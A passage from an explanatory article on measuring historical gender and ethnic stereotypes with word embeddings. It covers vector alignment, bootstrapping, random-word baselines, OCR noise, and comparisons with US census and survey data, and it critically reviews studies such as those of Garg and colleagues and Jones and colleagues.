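A poorly chosen word list mostly distorts the level of a bias score. Including "mom" in a list of housework words, for example, exaggerates the link between housework and women in every decade. The list can also create a false trend if its words change meaning. "Divorce" may be a worse marker of unpleasantness in one decade than in another. The same can happen if some words are too rare in the older books and drop out of the list.

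If the amplification that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured was equally strong in every decade, it would exaggerate a real trend but couldn't produce one by itself. Measuring bias along a single direction can mislead more. If writers stop linking "nurse" with explicitly female words but still use it like "receptionist" and "caregiver", its projection onto that direction will fall while much of the stereotype remains.

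To check whether word frequency distorts the scores, a researcher can shuffle the text of each decade, retrain the embeddings and recalculate the scores. Any trend that survives in the shuffled text comes from word frequencies and the training method. Shuffling can't detect a bad word list or a change in a word's meaning, so researchers also need to try alternative lists and read the sentences themselves.

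## Comparing word vectors from different periods

To measure a historical trend, a researcher splits a dated corpus into periods, trains separate word vectors on each and calculates the same association score in every period. The last step is to fit a line through the scores. Suppose these invented scores show how much closer a list of household words lies to female words than to male words:

| Decade | 1900s | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1940s |
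|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.017 per decade, so the association with women weakens. *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990* (2019) applies a more elaborate model, a Bayesian regression, to test whether the scores changed at all.

A change can be dated more precisely with shorter periods, but they contain less text, so the vectors are noisier. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) uses decades instead of single years to reduce this noise and to avoid the heavy computation of training and aligning vectors for 200 separate years.

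### When vectors need aligning

Training usually starts from random numbers, so the axes of the resulting space have no fixed meaning. Two decades could have exactly the same pattern of word use and still produce vectors that point in different directions. In this invented example, the second decade's vectors are the first decade's turned by 90 degrees:

| | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
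| she | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| he | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| cos(nurse, she) − cos(nurse, he) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

Rotating the whole space leaves the angles between word vectors unchanged, so the association score is the same in both decades. But the cosine between the two vectors for "nurse" is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, as if the word had completely changed its meaning.

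Scores such as WEAT compare words only within one period, so they don't require alignment. Jones and colleagues used aligned vectors, but a rotation could not have changed their scores. Alignment is necessary for measuring how far a word has moved from its earlier position, or for projecting words from 1900 onto a gender direction from 2000.

The most common method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. If the columns of W₁ and W₂ are the word vectors from two periods, the method looks for the matrix Q that minimises

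‖QW₁ − W₂‖², where QᵀQ = I

The expression adds up the squared distances between each word's two vectors. The condition on Q allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the cosine between any two vectors from the same period. In the example, Q rotates the first decade's vectors by 90 degrees, which makes the two vectors for "nurse" coincide.

With real vectors, no rotation aligns every word exactly. If many words have changed, the rotation that best fits the whole vocabulary may make stable words appear to move. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, instead fits the rotation to 210 anchor words.

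Incremental training starts each period from the previous period's vectors, which keeps the axes roughly in place and avoids a separate alignment step. However, a word that is rare in the new period receives few updates and may keep its old associations, so a stereotype could seem to persist only because there was too little text to change the vector.

Dynamic embeddings train all the periods together and add a penalty for movement between neighbouring ones. In *Dynamic Word Embeddings for Evolving Semantic Discovery* (2017), the penalty is

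(τ/2) Σ ‖U(t) − U(t − 1)‖²

where U(t) contains the vectors for period t. At τ = 0 the periods are unconnected, and as τ grows the vectors approach a single set for all periods. This helps when a word is missing from one period, because the neighbouring periods supply a plausible position. But *Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass* (2019) warns that pulling a word's vectors together can smooth away real differences. Its own method trains one set of vectors on the whole corpus, freezes it, and trains each period's vectors against that fixed set.

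*Quantifying Gender Bias Over Time Using Dynamic Word Embeddings* (Li, Bamler and Mandt) used a dynamic model to track changes in the gender direction itself in Google Books, US congressional records and United Nations debates. In all three, the direction changed most sharply during the women's movement of 1963 to 1980. Agreement between such different sources is encouraging, but the model's smoothing spreads an abrupt change over several years, so it is hard to tell from the curves exactly when the change began.

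### The HistWords vectors

Many historical studies of stereotypes rely on HistWords, a set of ready-made vectors for each decade. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky built it for *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), a study of how words change meaning. They used five Google Books collections and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which balances genres.

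| Corpus | Tokens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| English books, all genres | 850 billion | 1800–1999 |
| English fiction | 75 billion | 1800–1999 |
| COHA | 410 million | 1810–2009 |
| French books | 190 billion | 1800–1999 |
| German books | 43 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Chinese books | 60 billion | 1950–1999 |

The word2vec version has 300 numbers per word and uses a window of four words on each side. The researchers dropped words that occurred fewer than 500 times in a period of the Google data, or 100 times in COHA. A word list can therefore lose words in the early decades, which have fewer books.

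To validate the vectors, Hamilton and colleagues checked 28 known shifts in meaning, such as "broadcast" moving from sowing seed towards radio. With word2vec, the vectors trained on all English books showed every shift in the right direction, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. In the smaller COHA corpus, 87.5% were in the right direction and only half were significant. A study that finds no trend in a small corpus may therefore lack the data to detect one.

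Descriptions differ on whether each decade's vectors were trained independently. Jones and colleagues write that the vectors were independent until the final rotation. Hamilton and colleagues say that they started each decade's word2vec training from the previous decade's vectors, at least when they studied rates of change. If the ready-made vectors were also trained that way, associations of rare words could carry over from one decade to the next.

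### Random starts and small samples

Two training runs on the same text give slightly different scores because each starts from random numbers. A researcher can train several times and average the results. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) uses 80 runs per period and aligns them before averaging the vectors. A researcher who needs only an association score can average the scores without aligning the runs.

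Repeated training on the same corpus shows how much the algorithm varies. To test how much the result also depends on which documents happened to survive, researchers use bootstrapping. They draw documents at random from the corpus, with replacement, until the sample has as many documents as the original, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all. They then retrain on many such samples and recalculate the scores each time.

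In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models per setting on six small corpora. For all four algorithms, similarity scores varied more when the training documents varied than when only the random initialization changed. In opinions from a US appeals court, one sample placed "pregnancy" near "viability" and "abortion", while another placed it near "incarceration" and "visit". No word was among the ten nearest to "pregnancy" in all seven samples they list. They recommend averaging over bootstrap samples, especially for small corpora.

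Repeatedly retraining embeddings takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno and Manning, 2024) gives a faster method for GloVe, which uses a formula to estimate the uncertainty of each vector.

In the household example, suppose 95% of bootstrap samples give slopes between −0.026 and −0.008. The decline then doesn't depend on a few unusual books. If the range were −0.040 to 0.006, the five scores would be weak evidence of a decline.

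Bootstrapping cannot correct an error that affects every sample from a small corpus. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (Dukić, Barić and colleagues, 2025) used 53 million words for 2000–2004 and 1.75 billion for 2020–2024. For each period, it measured how much closer nouns lay to their synonyms than to unrelated words. The gap rose from 0.08 to 0.27, probably because the later corpus was larger, since the nouns surely did not become that much closer in meaning to their synonyms.

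An association score is a difference between cosine similarities, so a constant stereotype could seem to strengthen as the archive grows. Cutting every period's text to the size of the smallest would remove the difference in size, but would make all the vectors equally poor.

### Words that change their meaning

Garg and colleagues found that "hysterical" was one of the five words most associated with women in COHA in 1920 but was not among the top 100 in 1990. Doctors had once used it as a catch-all diagnosis for women, and it later became a more general word. The fall in its score could reflect the end of a diagnosis more than a change in how writers saw women's emotions. In the same vectors, "emotional" became more strongly associated with women.

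Jones and colleagues kept their word lists fixed, although reviewers suggested changing them along with the language. They argued that if both the words and the vectors changed, nobody could tell which had changed the score. They also knew of no principled way to choose the right words for science in 1830. These are good reasons, but the concept that a fixed list measures can still change over time. Their science list included "NASA", which was not founded until 1958. Removing "NASA", "Einstein" and "Shakespeare" made no substantive difference to the results.

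A researcher can check each list word's nearest neighbours in every period and repeat the analysis without any words whose meanings have shifted. Aligned vectors help find such words, but they also show change where there is none. The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes a test by Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, who drew 30 samples of text, all from 1999. Word meanings could hardly have changed between the samples, yet the measured change was significantly above zero.

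The same researchers also mixed text from different years so that every period had a similar mix. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed two laws: frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster. Both patterns also appeared in the mixed text, though more weakly. This test used count-based vectors instead of word2vec, but it shows why a measured shift needs to be compared with results from text in which no shift took place.

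### The changing mix of books

Even perfect word vectors describe only the books in the corpus. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) found that scientific writing took up a growing share of Google Books during the twentieth century. One sign is that "Figure", as in a caption, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the largest changes in the English data were increases in the use of opening and closing parentheses.

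A change in a corpus's mix of genres can produce a trend even if no author changes how they write. Suppose the household words score 0.10 in fiction and 0.02 in academic writing throughout the century. Academic writing grows from 10% to 50% of the corpus, and fiction makes up the rest. If the combined score is roughly the weighted average, it falls from 0.092 to 0.060, which readers might mistake for a fading stereotype.

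Google Books also contains about one copy of each book, however many people read it, so prolific authors get extra weight. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the fiction data, "Lanny" was more common than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War.

Pechenick and colleagues recommend the second version of the English fiction collection, from 2012, because medical journals had contaminated the first. Hamilton and colleagues cite the 2012 release as their source, so the HistWords fiction vectors should avoid the worst of this problem. The all-genre vectors still have it. When Hamilton and colleagues listed the words that had changed most since 1900, they found that scientific terms dominated the all-genre list and switched to fiction.

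A balanced corpus such as COHA is another safeguard, but it is about 2,000 times smaller than the all-genre collection. *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language* notes that a balanced corpus may also hide real changes in what the public prefers to read. A trend that appears in both COHA and Google Books is more convincing than one found in only one of them.

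### Slopes of random words

None of these checks measures how large a slope would arise between unrelated words. Jones and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly building lists of randomly chosen words, 1,000 times in all, and measuring how the association between them changed across the HistWords decades. The slopes for gender with family, career, science and the arts all lay outside the range expected by chance.

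Suppose the same procedure for the household example gives 1,000 slopes centred on zero, and only 12 are at least as far from zero as −0.017. Unrelated words would then produce a trend this steep about 1% of the time. If 200 slopes were that steep, the decline would be unremarkable, even if bootstrapping had shown it to be stable. If the random slopes were instead centred on −0.012, most of the decline would be general drift, and only −0.005 per decade would be specific to household words.

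A baseline that chooses both word lists at random can miss a drift that affects only the gender words. For example, "she" may become more common, and Valentini and colleagues found that similarity varies with word frequency even in shuffled text. A stricter baseline would keep the real gender words and replace only the other words with random ones of similar frequency. At least one published trend, in Wikipedia text, is weaker when compared with a random-word baseline.

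### Noisy scans of Caribbean newspapers

Researchers get older texts through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns scanned pages into text. Early printers used a long "s" that resembles an "f", so OCR turns "same" into "fame" and "said" into "faid". Pechenick and colleagues found that a decline in such errors accounted for many of the largest changes in Google Books after the 1800s. Misreadings also split a word's occurrences among several spellings, which leaves less evidence for each vector. Older pages generally contain more errors, so the drop in errors over time can look like a change in language.

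Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, worked with about 13,000 scanned issues of English-language Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to the 1870s. They corrected simple errors with rules, then compared splitting the text into whole words with splitting it into frequent word fragments. To test the vectors, they listed 110 common misspellings, such as "goverament" for "government", and checked whether the correct word was among each misspelling's five nearest neighbours.

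| Best setting for each method | Overlap of 20 nearest neighbours across five runs (0 to 1) | Misspellings with the correct word nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 0.66 | 41% |
| Whole words | 0.65 | 64% |

The two figures in each row of the table come from different settings. Models using word fragments gave somewhat more stable vectors, but whole-word models handled misspellings much better. Borenstein and colleagues chose a whole-word model with an overlap of 0.59 that found 64% of the correct words. Selecting for stability alone would have led to a model that recognised fewer misspelt words.

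They then trained separate vectors for 1751–1790, 1791–1825 and 1826–1876 and ran WEAT on each. Enslaved and free Black people rarely appeared by name in the newspapers, and no list of typical names existed, so the researchers compared the names of Caribbean and European countries instead, which is a loose substitute for race. Their list for Africa, used in a parallel test, includes "guinea", which was also the name of a British coin.

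The difference between women and men in their associations with family and career grew over the three periods, as did the difference between Caribbean and European countries. The association of Caribbean countries with manual labour was strongest in the earlier periods. Borenstein and colleagues suggest a link with white migrants, who arrived from 1750 onwards with varied occupations. Another possible explanation is that advertisements for the sale of enslaved people listed skills such as cooking.

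The growing differences are less certain than the manual labour result because they could come from the increase in text. The last period has about four times as many issues as the first, and noise in the early vectors would scatter the words' scores and lower the WEAT effect size. Training vectors on equal amounts of text from each period would test this. More text can't so easily explain the manual labour result, because that association weakened as the archive grew. With only three periods, though, either pattern could depend on which newspapers survived from each period and which islands they came from.

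In a separate analysis of adjectives, "poor" became more closely associated with women and non-white people over time. Borenstein and colleagues think the word may have shifted from describing poverty to expressing pity. If so, the newspapers were not necessarily describing more of these people as lacking money.

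## Testing the scores against a century of US census data

Testing what the scores measure requires evidence from outside the text, because bootstrapping and random-word baselines only show whether a trend is stable. For occupations, the US census provides this evidence because it records how many women and men held each job. Garg and colleagues compared census figures with embedding scores for every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Some numbers in their study, published in 2018, differ from those in their 2017 preprint. Their score, the relative norm difference, is positive here for words closer to words for women and negative for words closer to words for men.

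The researchers used the HistWords vectors for the historical scores. The paper describes these as trained on both Google Books and COHA, but according to a correction on the project's code page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes*, they were trained only on COHA, the smaller but balanced corpus. For the present day, the researchers used word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

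The male and female word lists each had 20 words, half of them family terms such as "son" and "aunt". One of the female words is "femen", probably a typo for "females".

The census has changed its job categories over time, so the researchers used records that recode every job into the 1950 categories. They then matched these categories to single words by hand. Chemical and electrical engineers both became "engineer", and chemists counted as both "chemist" and "scientist".

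The main analysis expresses women's share of a job as the percentage of women minus the percentage of men. If 12% of the workers are women, the figure is 12 − 88 = −76. An appendix repeats the main charts with log-odds instead:

log(p / (1 − p)), which for 12% is log(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −1.99

The percentage difference and the log-odds are both zero at an even split, but log-odds give more weight to changes near the extremes. A rise from 2% to 4% women adds 0.71 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. The percentage difference rises by four points in both cases. The choice of measure made little difference to the results.

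### Occupation scores and women's share of jobs

In the Google News vectors, the share of women in each of 66 occupations in 2015 explained half the variation in the scores. In the table, r² is the proportion of variation explained (the square of the correlation).

| Vectors | r² | Fitted score for a job with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.499 | −0.012 |
| COHA, all decades together, word2vec | 0.236 | −0.038 |
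| Common Crawl, GloVe | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Wikipedia and newswire, GloVe | 0.105 | 0.010 |

The Common Crawl result corresponds to a correlation of 0.39, which is surprisingly low given that Caliskan and colleagues found 0.90 with GloVe vectors also trained on Common Crawl. The studies used different occupations, gender words and scores, and those choices evidently affect the result a great deal.

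Garg and colleagues interpret the negative offset in COHA, where evenly split jobs score below zero, as an additional bias against women. But the sign of the offset varies between embeddings, and in COHA it is so large that the fitted line gives even an all-female occupation a score of about −0.013. Writers are unlikely to have thought of such jobs as male. Differences in word frequency, or the averaging of each group's vectors, could explain the offset better.

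Within each decade of COHA, the scores correlated significantly with women's share of occupations, with r² between 0.123 in the 1990s and 0.287 in the 1930s. A single line for all decades fit almost as well (r² = 0.236) as a model that let the line's level vary by decade (r² = 0.298). Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade. In their preprint, for example, a score of −0.05 corresponds to a workforce that is 12% women.

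The lines fitted to separate decades, listed in the published appendix, show that the same score can correspond to different percentages of women. A score of −0.05 corresponds to 17% women in the 1930s and 47% in the 1950s. The 1990s line gives −0.044 to an occupation with no women, so no percentage of women corresponds to −0.05 in that decade. A score can rank occupations within a decade, but it can't be converted into a percentage without knowing the decade.

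The average occupation score moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's average share of the same occupations rose. The two curves lie close together on the published chart, partly because the researchers used the regression to align their scales.

Job shares also explain less of this trend than they appear to in the chart. In the model with a separate level for each decade, the score of an occupation with a constant share of women rose by 0.023 between the 1950s and the 1990s. Job shares alone would have raised the score that much only if women's share had grown by about 48 percentage points, far more than it did. Most of the rise must have another source. Writers may have changed how they described women's work, but a change in the relative frequency of male and female words could have a similar effect.

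For gender, Garg and colleagues compared only the averages. A harder test would be to check whether the occupations that gained the most women also had the largest changes in score.

### Stereotypes explain the scores better than job shares

For 44 occupations, the researchers also had stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. They tried to predict the Google News scores from job shares, from the ratings, and from both.

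| Predictor | r² |
|---|---|
| Women's share of the job | 0.452 |
| Crowd rating of the stereotype | 0.655 |
| Both together | 0.669 |

When the regression included both predictors, people's ratings of how feminine each occupation is remained highly significant (p < 0.00001), but the share of women employed in it did not (p = 0.203). Among occupations that people consider equally feminine, knowing the share of women barely improves the prediction of an occupation's score. Scores still tend to differ between occupations that employ the same share of women but have different stereotypes.

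A second analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers used job shares to predict the scores and the ratings separately, and the errors in the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.81. Occupations that people considered more feminine than their workforce would suggest also tended to have more feminine vectors.

A group's share of an occupation in the census predicts the scores largely because it predicts stereotypes. A change in an occupation's score is therefore better evidence about how people wrote about the job than about who did it. For the same reason, a perfect match with the census would be the wrong target for a measure of stereotypes.

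The regression doesn't rule out a separate effect of job shares. The effects of job shares and ratings are hard to separate because there were only 44 occupations and job shares alone explained 54% of the variation in the ratings. The census figures are also a rougher match for the vectors, because they describe the US workforce in one year while the news articles cover several. Errors in one predictor tend to lower its estimated effect and raise the other's.

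Some differences between scores and job shares have little to do with stereotypes. "Secretary" scored as much less female than the share of women in the job would predict, probably because news articles often use the word for cabinet ministers. No comparable crowd ratings exist from 1910, so nobody can repeat the regression for the early decades.

### Adjectives for women and men

To check personality stereotypes, Garg and colleagues used two surveys, published in 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly adjectives were associated with men or women. They compared the ratings of 230 adjectives with word vectors from the 1970s and the 1990s. Both relationships were statistically significant but weak, with the ratings explaining less than a tenth of the variation. The article gives an r² of at least 0.095, although a regression table in its appendix gives 0.062 for the 1970s.

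Because the link is so weak, the score of any single adjective is unreliable. The ten adjectives most associated with women in the 1990s include "maternal" and "caring", but also "morbid" and "artificial". Averages over many adjectives should be more reliable.

The researchers averaged the scores of 28 words for competence, mostly for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful". From the 1960s to the 1990s this average moved towards women by 0.005 per decade (p = 0.0036), though it still leaned male. At that rate it would have become neutral a little after 2020. The scores of 25 words for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", did not change significantly.

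The appearance words also moved slightly towards women, by about 0.002 per decade, and the difference between their slope and that of the intelligence words is about as large as its own standard error. The data therefore don't establish that writers came to describe women as more intelligent while still dwelling on their looks. Over the same decades, occupations with a constant share of women moved towards women by 0.006 per decade, so the change in the intelligence words may be part of a general drift. A baseline of random adjectives would show whether it was.

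### The break between the 1960s and 1970s

Garg and colleagues also looked for sudden changes. They scored a longer list of adjectives in every decade and correlated the scores for every pair of decades. The decades formed two blocks, one up to the 1960s and one from the 1970s onwards.

The test of the break between the 1960s and 1970s began with the difference between the two decades' correlations with each of the other seven decades. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, then compared these seven differences with the 49 from all the other pairs of neighbouring decades. The two sets differed significantly (p = 0.00007).

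That p-value overstates the certainty. The test assumes that the seven differences are independent, but they all involve the same two sets of vectors. If the 1970s vectors were unusually noisy, all seven differences would shift together.

The date of the break also depends on the method. The researchers repeated the analysis with singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses a table of co-occurrence counts, and with occupations in place of adjectives.

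| Training method | Largest break for adjectives | Largest break for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1960s to 1970s | 1980s to 1990s |
| SVD | 1970s to 1980s | 1970s to 1980s |

The later date can't be dismissed as noise from a random start. SVD doesn't have that problem, according to the documentation of JeSemE, a website for exploring historical word meanings.

Garg and colleagues link the break to the women's movement but describe their work as exploratory rather than causal. In dynamic embeddings of three other collections, Li and colleagues also found the sharpest change at about that time. Portrayals of women therefore probably changed between the 1960s and the 1980s. Attributing the change to the movement is harder, because women were also entering paid work and higher education, and the scores cannot separate these causes.

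A change in the corpus's sources could also cause a break. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, COHA's fiction comes mainly from Project Gutenberg until 1930 and from scanned books until 1990. Its newspapers come from historical archives until 1980, and from a corpus of contemporary English and other sources from 1990. Neither switch falls between the 1960s and the 1970s, which suggests that the break there reflects a real change in how people wrote. But the newspaper switch may have contributed to the later breaks in the table.

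Garg and colleagues present Hispanic surnames as a control group, because no single event dominated the history of Hispanic immigration and the surnames' scores seemed to change gradually. But their test found a significant break between the 1920s and the 1930s (p = 0.0016), just when the corpus's source of fiction changed. The test may therefore detect changes in a corpus as well as changes in society.

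### Asian surnames

To study ethnic stereotypes, the researchers chose 20 surnames each for Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. They began with names that were common within a group or belonged mostly to its members, and kept those that appeared most often in the historical vectors. Most names on the Asian list are Chinese, such as "wong" and "chen", but it also includes "kim", "singh" and "khan".

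Job shares predicted the ethnic scores less well than the gender scores. In the Google News vectors, r² was 0.279 for Hispanic surnames and only 0.065 for Asian surnames. The ten occupations closest to the Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "scientist", which Garg and colleagues connect with the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority". But the list also included "official" and "secretary", which suggests that reports about Asian governments shaped the vectors too.

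For personality traits, the researchers used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose traits they considered typical of various groups, including Chinese people. The percentage who chose a trait predicted its association with Chinese surnames in the matching decade, with an r² of 0.146. Changes in the percentages between 1933 and 1969 predicted changes in that association much better, with an r² of 0.472. The gender analysis lacks a test like this second one, which is harder to pass because a general drift in the scores can't produce the correlation. But the test covers only 12 traits, and Princeton students weren't typical Americans.

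Later work also found that embeddings match surveys better for gender than for race. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "judge" and "thug", on 17 dimensions including gender, race and power. The choice of dimension affected accuracy more than the choice of embedding method. Embeddings captured individual beliefs more easily when those beliefs were extreme and widely shared. Joseph and Morgan cite correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity from the earlier study. These appear to be that study's r² values, 0.655 and 0.146, so the correlations would be 0.81 and 0.38.

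In the vectors for the 1910s, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By the 1990s they included "passive", "sensitive" and "complacent", which Garg and colleagues identify as modern stereotypes of Asian Americans. The 1990s list also contains "dissolute", "forceful" and "haughty", which don't fit those stereotypes.

A list of words used to describe outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", gave a more systematic measure of the trend. The association between these words and Asian surnames fell over the century, except around the Second World War.

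Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues tested a similar score with GloVe vectors trained on COHA and a longer list of Asian surnames. The most frequent surnames gave an exaggerated result, probably because many belonged to historical figures such as Mao. When they scored each decade separately and accounted for the uncertainty in the vectors, they found no significant trend. They could have missed a real decline, because their surname list and training method differed from the original study's and a single decade of COHA contains few Asian surnames. Still, the evidence for a steady decline is weaker than it appears in the original chart.

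The proposed causes of the breaks are also uncertain. Garg and colleagues found a significant break between the 1950s and the 1960s (p = 0.011), which they link to the 1965 Immigration and Nationality Act, and another between the 1970s and the 1980s (p = 0.0007), which they link to continued immigration and the growth of a second generation. But about half the text from the 1960s predates the Act. If the Act had changed how people wrote about Asian Americans, the clearest break should come between the 1960s and the 1970s, but the change between those decades was not significant (p = 0.30).

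### Why Black Americans are missing

The method needs surnames that distinguish one group from another, and many do. The demographer Joshua Comenetz, quoted by Carolina Demography (2016), found that in many cases over 90% of the people with a surname belong to a single racial or ethnic group. But Black and White Americans share many of the most common surnames. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that the people with the top five surnames (Smith, Johnson, Williams, Brown and Jones) are mainly White or Black.

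The study therefore leaves Black Americans out. It spans segregation and the civil rights movement without measuring how portrayals of them changed.

The overlap also affects the Asian and Hispanic scores, which use White surnames as a baseline. "Jackson" is on the list of White surnames, but 53% of people with that name in 2010 were Black, according to a tabulation of census data on the forum City-Data. The baseline must therefore include some text about Black Americans. Researchers could use group labels instead of surnames, but the usual labels for Black Americans changed during the century.

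### Islam and terrorism in the New York Times

Garg and colleagues also trained GloVe vectors on 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1988 to 2005. They compared how close words for Islam and words for Christianity were to words related to terrorism. The words for Islam were closer throughout, and the gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

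The Islamic list includes words that often appear in reports on politics and war, such as "ayatollah", "emir", "sunni" and "shiite", while the Christian list has more religious terms, such as "baptism", "salvation" and "gospel". The terrorism list also contains general words for conflict, including "military", "war" and "soldier". A newspaper could therefore produce a large gap by covering wars in Muslim countries, even if its writers never suggested that Muslims were prone to terrorism.

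The timing is imprecise as well, because each set of vectors covers three years. The point labelled 2000 includes articles from 1999 to 2001, some of them published after the September 11 attacks. According to the code page, the New York Times vectors have been lost, although researchers can still train new ones from the original articles.

### Tweets and gender gaps in 99 countries

Scores can be compared across places as well as decades. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, collected English-language tweets from 100 days in 2018. They trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The number of tweets ranged from 98,000 in Mauritius to 122 million in the United Kingdom, but they used at most 10 million from any one place.

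They grouped words into themes such as government, childcare and threat, and projected each theme onto a line from male to female words. They then compared the results with 18 measures from the World Economic Forum's gender gap report and five US statistics. These were some of the strongest relationships:

| Places | Theme | Where the theme leaned more female | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Government | Women had more political power | 0.28 |
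| Countries | Workplace | Women held more professional and technical jobs | 0.27 |
| Countries | Community | The economic gender gap was wider | 0.33 |
| US states | Threat | Women earned less relative to men | 0.51 |
| US states | Crime | Fewer state legislators were women | 0.42 |
| US states | Science and engineering | Women earned more of the maths and computing degrees | 0.28 |

Four sets of random words never exceeded 0.09. The themes also tended to match related subjects. Government words, for example, tracked women's political power but were almost unrelated to gaps in education and health.

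No theme tracked the sex ratio at birth, years under a female head of state, or survey measures of wage equality (R² was at most 0.07). The sex ratio barely varies between countries, so there was little to predict. The weak result for wages is more informative, because pay produced the strongest result among the US states. The childcare and victimhood themes, which tracked some gaps between countries, were also less useful for the states.

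Friedman and colleagues suggest that the result for threat words arises because men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened. That is a large inference from a correlation. The published results include threat words only for the states and government words only for the countries, so readers can't see whether either relationship holds in both.

Some of the figures are probably too high. For each theme, a program used data from 20% of the places to choose the most useful words, then calculated R² for all the places, including that 20%. The researchers also chose the combination of training method and score that gave the strongest results. In a comparison that used all the data to choose the words, the R² for threat words and pay was 0.61 with word2vec but 0.30 with GloVe.

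Using only English made the vectors easier to compare, but in many countries it excluded most of what people write. English-speaking Twitter users may be richer or more educated than their neighbours, and this difference probably varies by country. The analysis did not control for national income or for the relative frequency of male and female words. Van Loon and colleagues' study of US cities shows how much differences in that frequency can matter.

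## Which stereotypes faded and which persisted in print

Studies of stereotypes in up to two centuries of English-language print seem to conflict. Some find that the link between women and the home has weakened since 1800, while others find that books describe stigmatised groups about as negatively as they did a century ago. Much of the conflict arises because studies differ in whether they measure strength (the size of an association score), content (which words lie closest to a group) or valence (how positive or negative those words are).

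In this invented example, a positive score means a trait is closer to words for poor people than to words for rich people. The valence ratings run from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive).

| Trait | Valence | Score in 1800 | Score in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| careless | −2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| brave | +2 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The trait closest to poor people changed from "lazy" in 1800 to "careless" in 1990, but both words have a valence of −2. The strength of the top association fell from 0.10 to 0.02. The same vectors can therefore support a finding of change, stability or decline, depending on whether a researcher measures content, valence or strength.

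### Career, family, science and the arts

Jones and colleagues measured the strength of gender stereotypes in the all-genre HistWords vectors, which cover Google Books from 1800 to 2000. They used words from Implicit Association Tests, eight for each gender and eight for each of four domains. For each decade, they scored each domain by the usual measure, the difference between its words' average cosine similarity to the male words and to the female words. Career and science leaned male, and family and the arts leaned female.

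The average size of the four scores fell from 0.054 in the first decade to 0.019 in the last. This may exaggerate the decline, because the average ignores the sign of each score, so noise in the early vectors, which were trained on less text, would raise the early average. The trends for the separate domains avoid this problem because they keep the signs. All four scores moved towards zero, although the trend for science would not remain statistically significant after correcting for four tests.

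For two of the domains, the researchers also looked at the male and female words separately:

| Domain | Change per decade in similarity to female words | Change per decade in similarity to male words |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.0006 (not significant) | 0.0021 |
| Career | 0.0016 | −0.0001 (not significant) |

Jones and colleagues found that women became more associated with careers and men with family, while the traditional associations hardly changed. Men's link with family grew at least as fast as women's link with careers, and the difference between the two trends was not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers had expected women's link with careers to grow faster, in keeping with what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called the "second shift", the housework that women still do after a day of paid work.

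The evidence that the bias scores fell is stronger than the evidence that the old associations persisted. A bias score is a difference between cosines, so anything that raises all the cosines equally cancels out, but it would still distort the trend in a single cosine. If every cosine rose by 0.001 per decade for reasons unrelated to gender, such as the growing amount of text, then without that rise the old associations would have weakened too. The link between men and careers would have fallen by about 0.0011 per decade and the link between women and family by 0.0004.

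The decline in the bias scores also has several possible causes. Over the two centuries, the mix of books changed and more women became scientists. Jones and colleagues add that attitudes in the population might have stayed the same while people with milder stereotypes began to publish. They suggest labelling books by the author's gender to distinguish changes in attitudes from changes in who published.

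### Feminine and masculine traits

In *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, Bhatia and Bhatia (2021) asked which personality traits lost their gender associations. They preregistered their analysis and used the word vectors that Garg and colleagues had trained on each decade of COHA from the 1910s to the 1990s. They took the traits from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, the Personal Attributes Questionnaire and a list by Mary Ann Cejka and Alice Eagly. The masculine traits include "dominant" and "independent", and the feminine traits include "gentle" and "affectionate".

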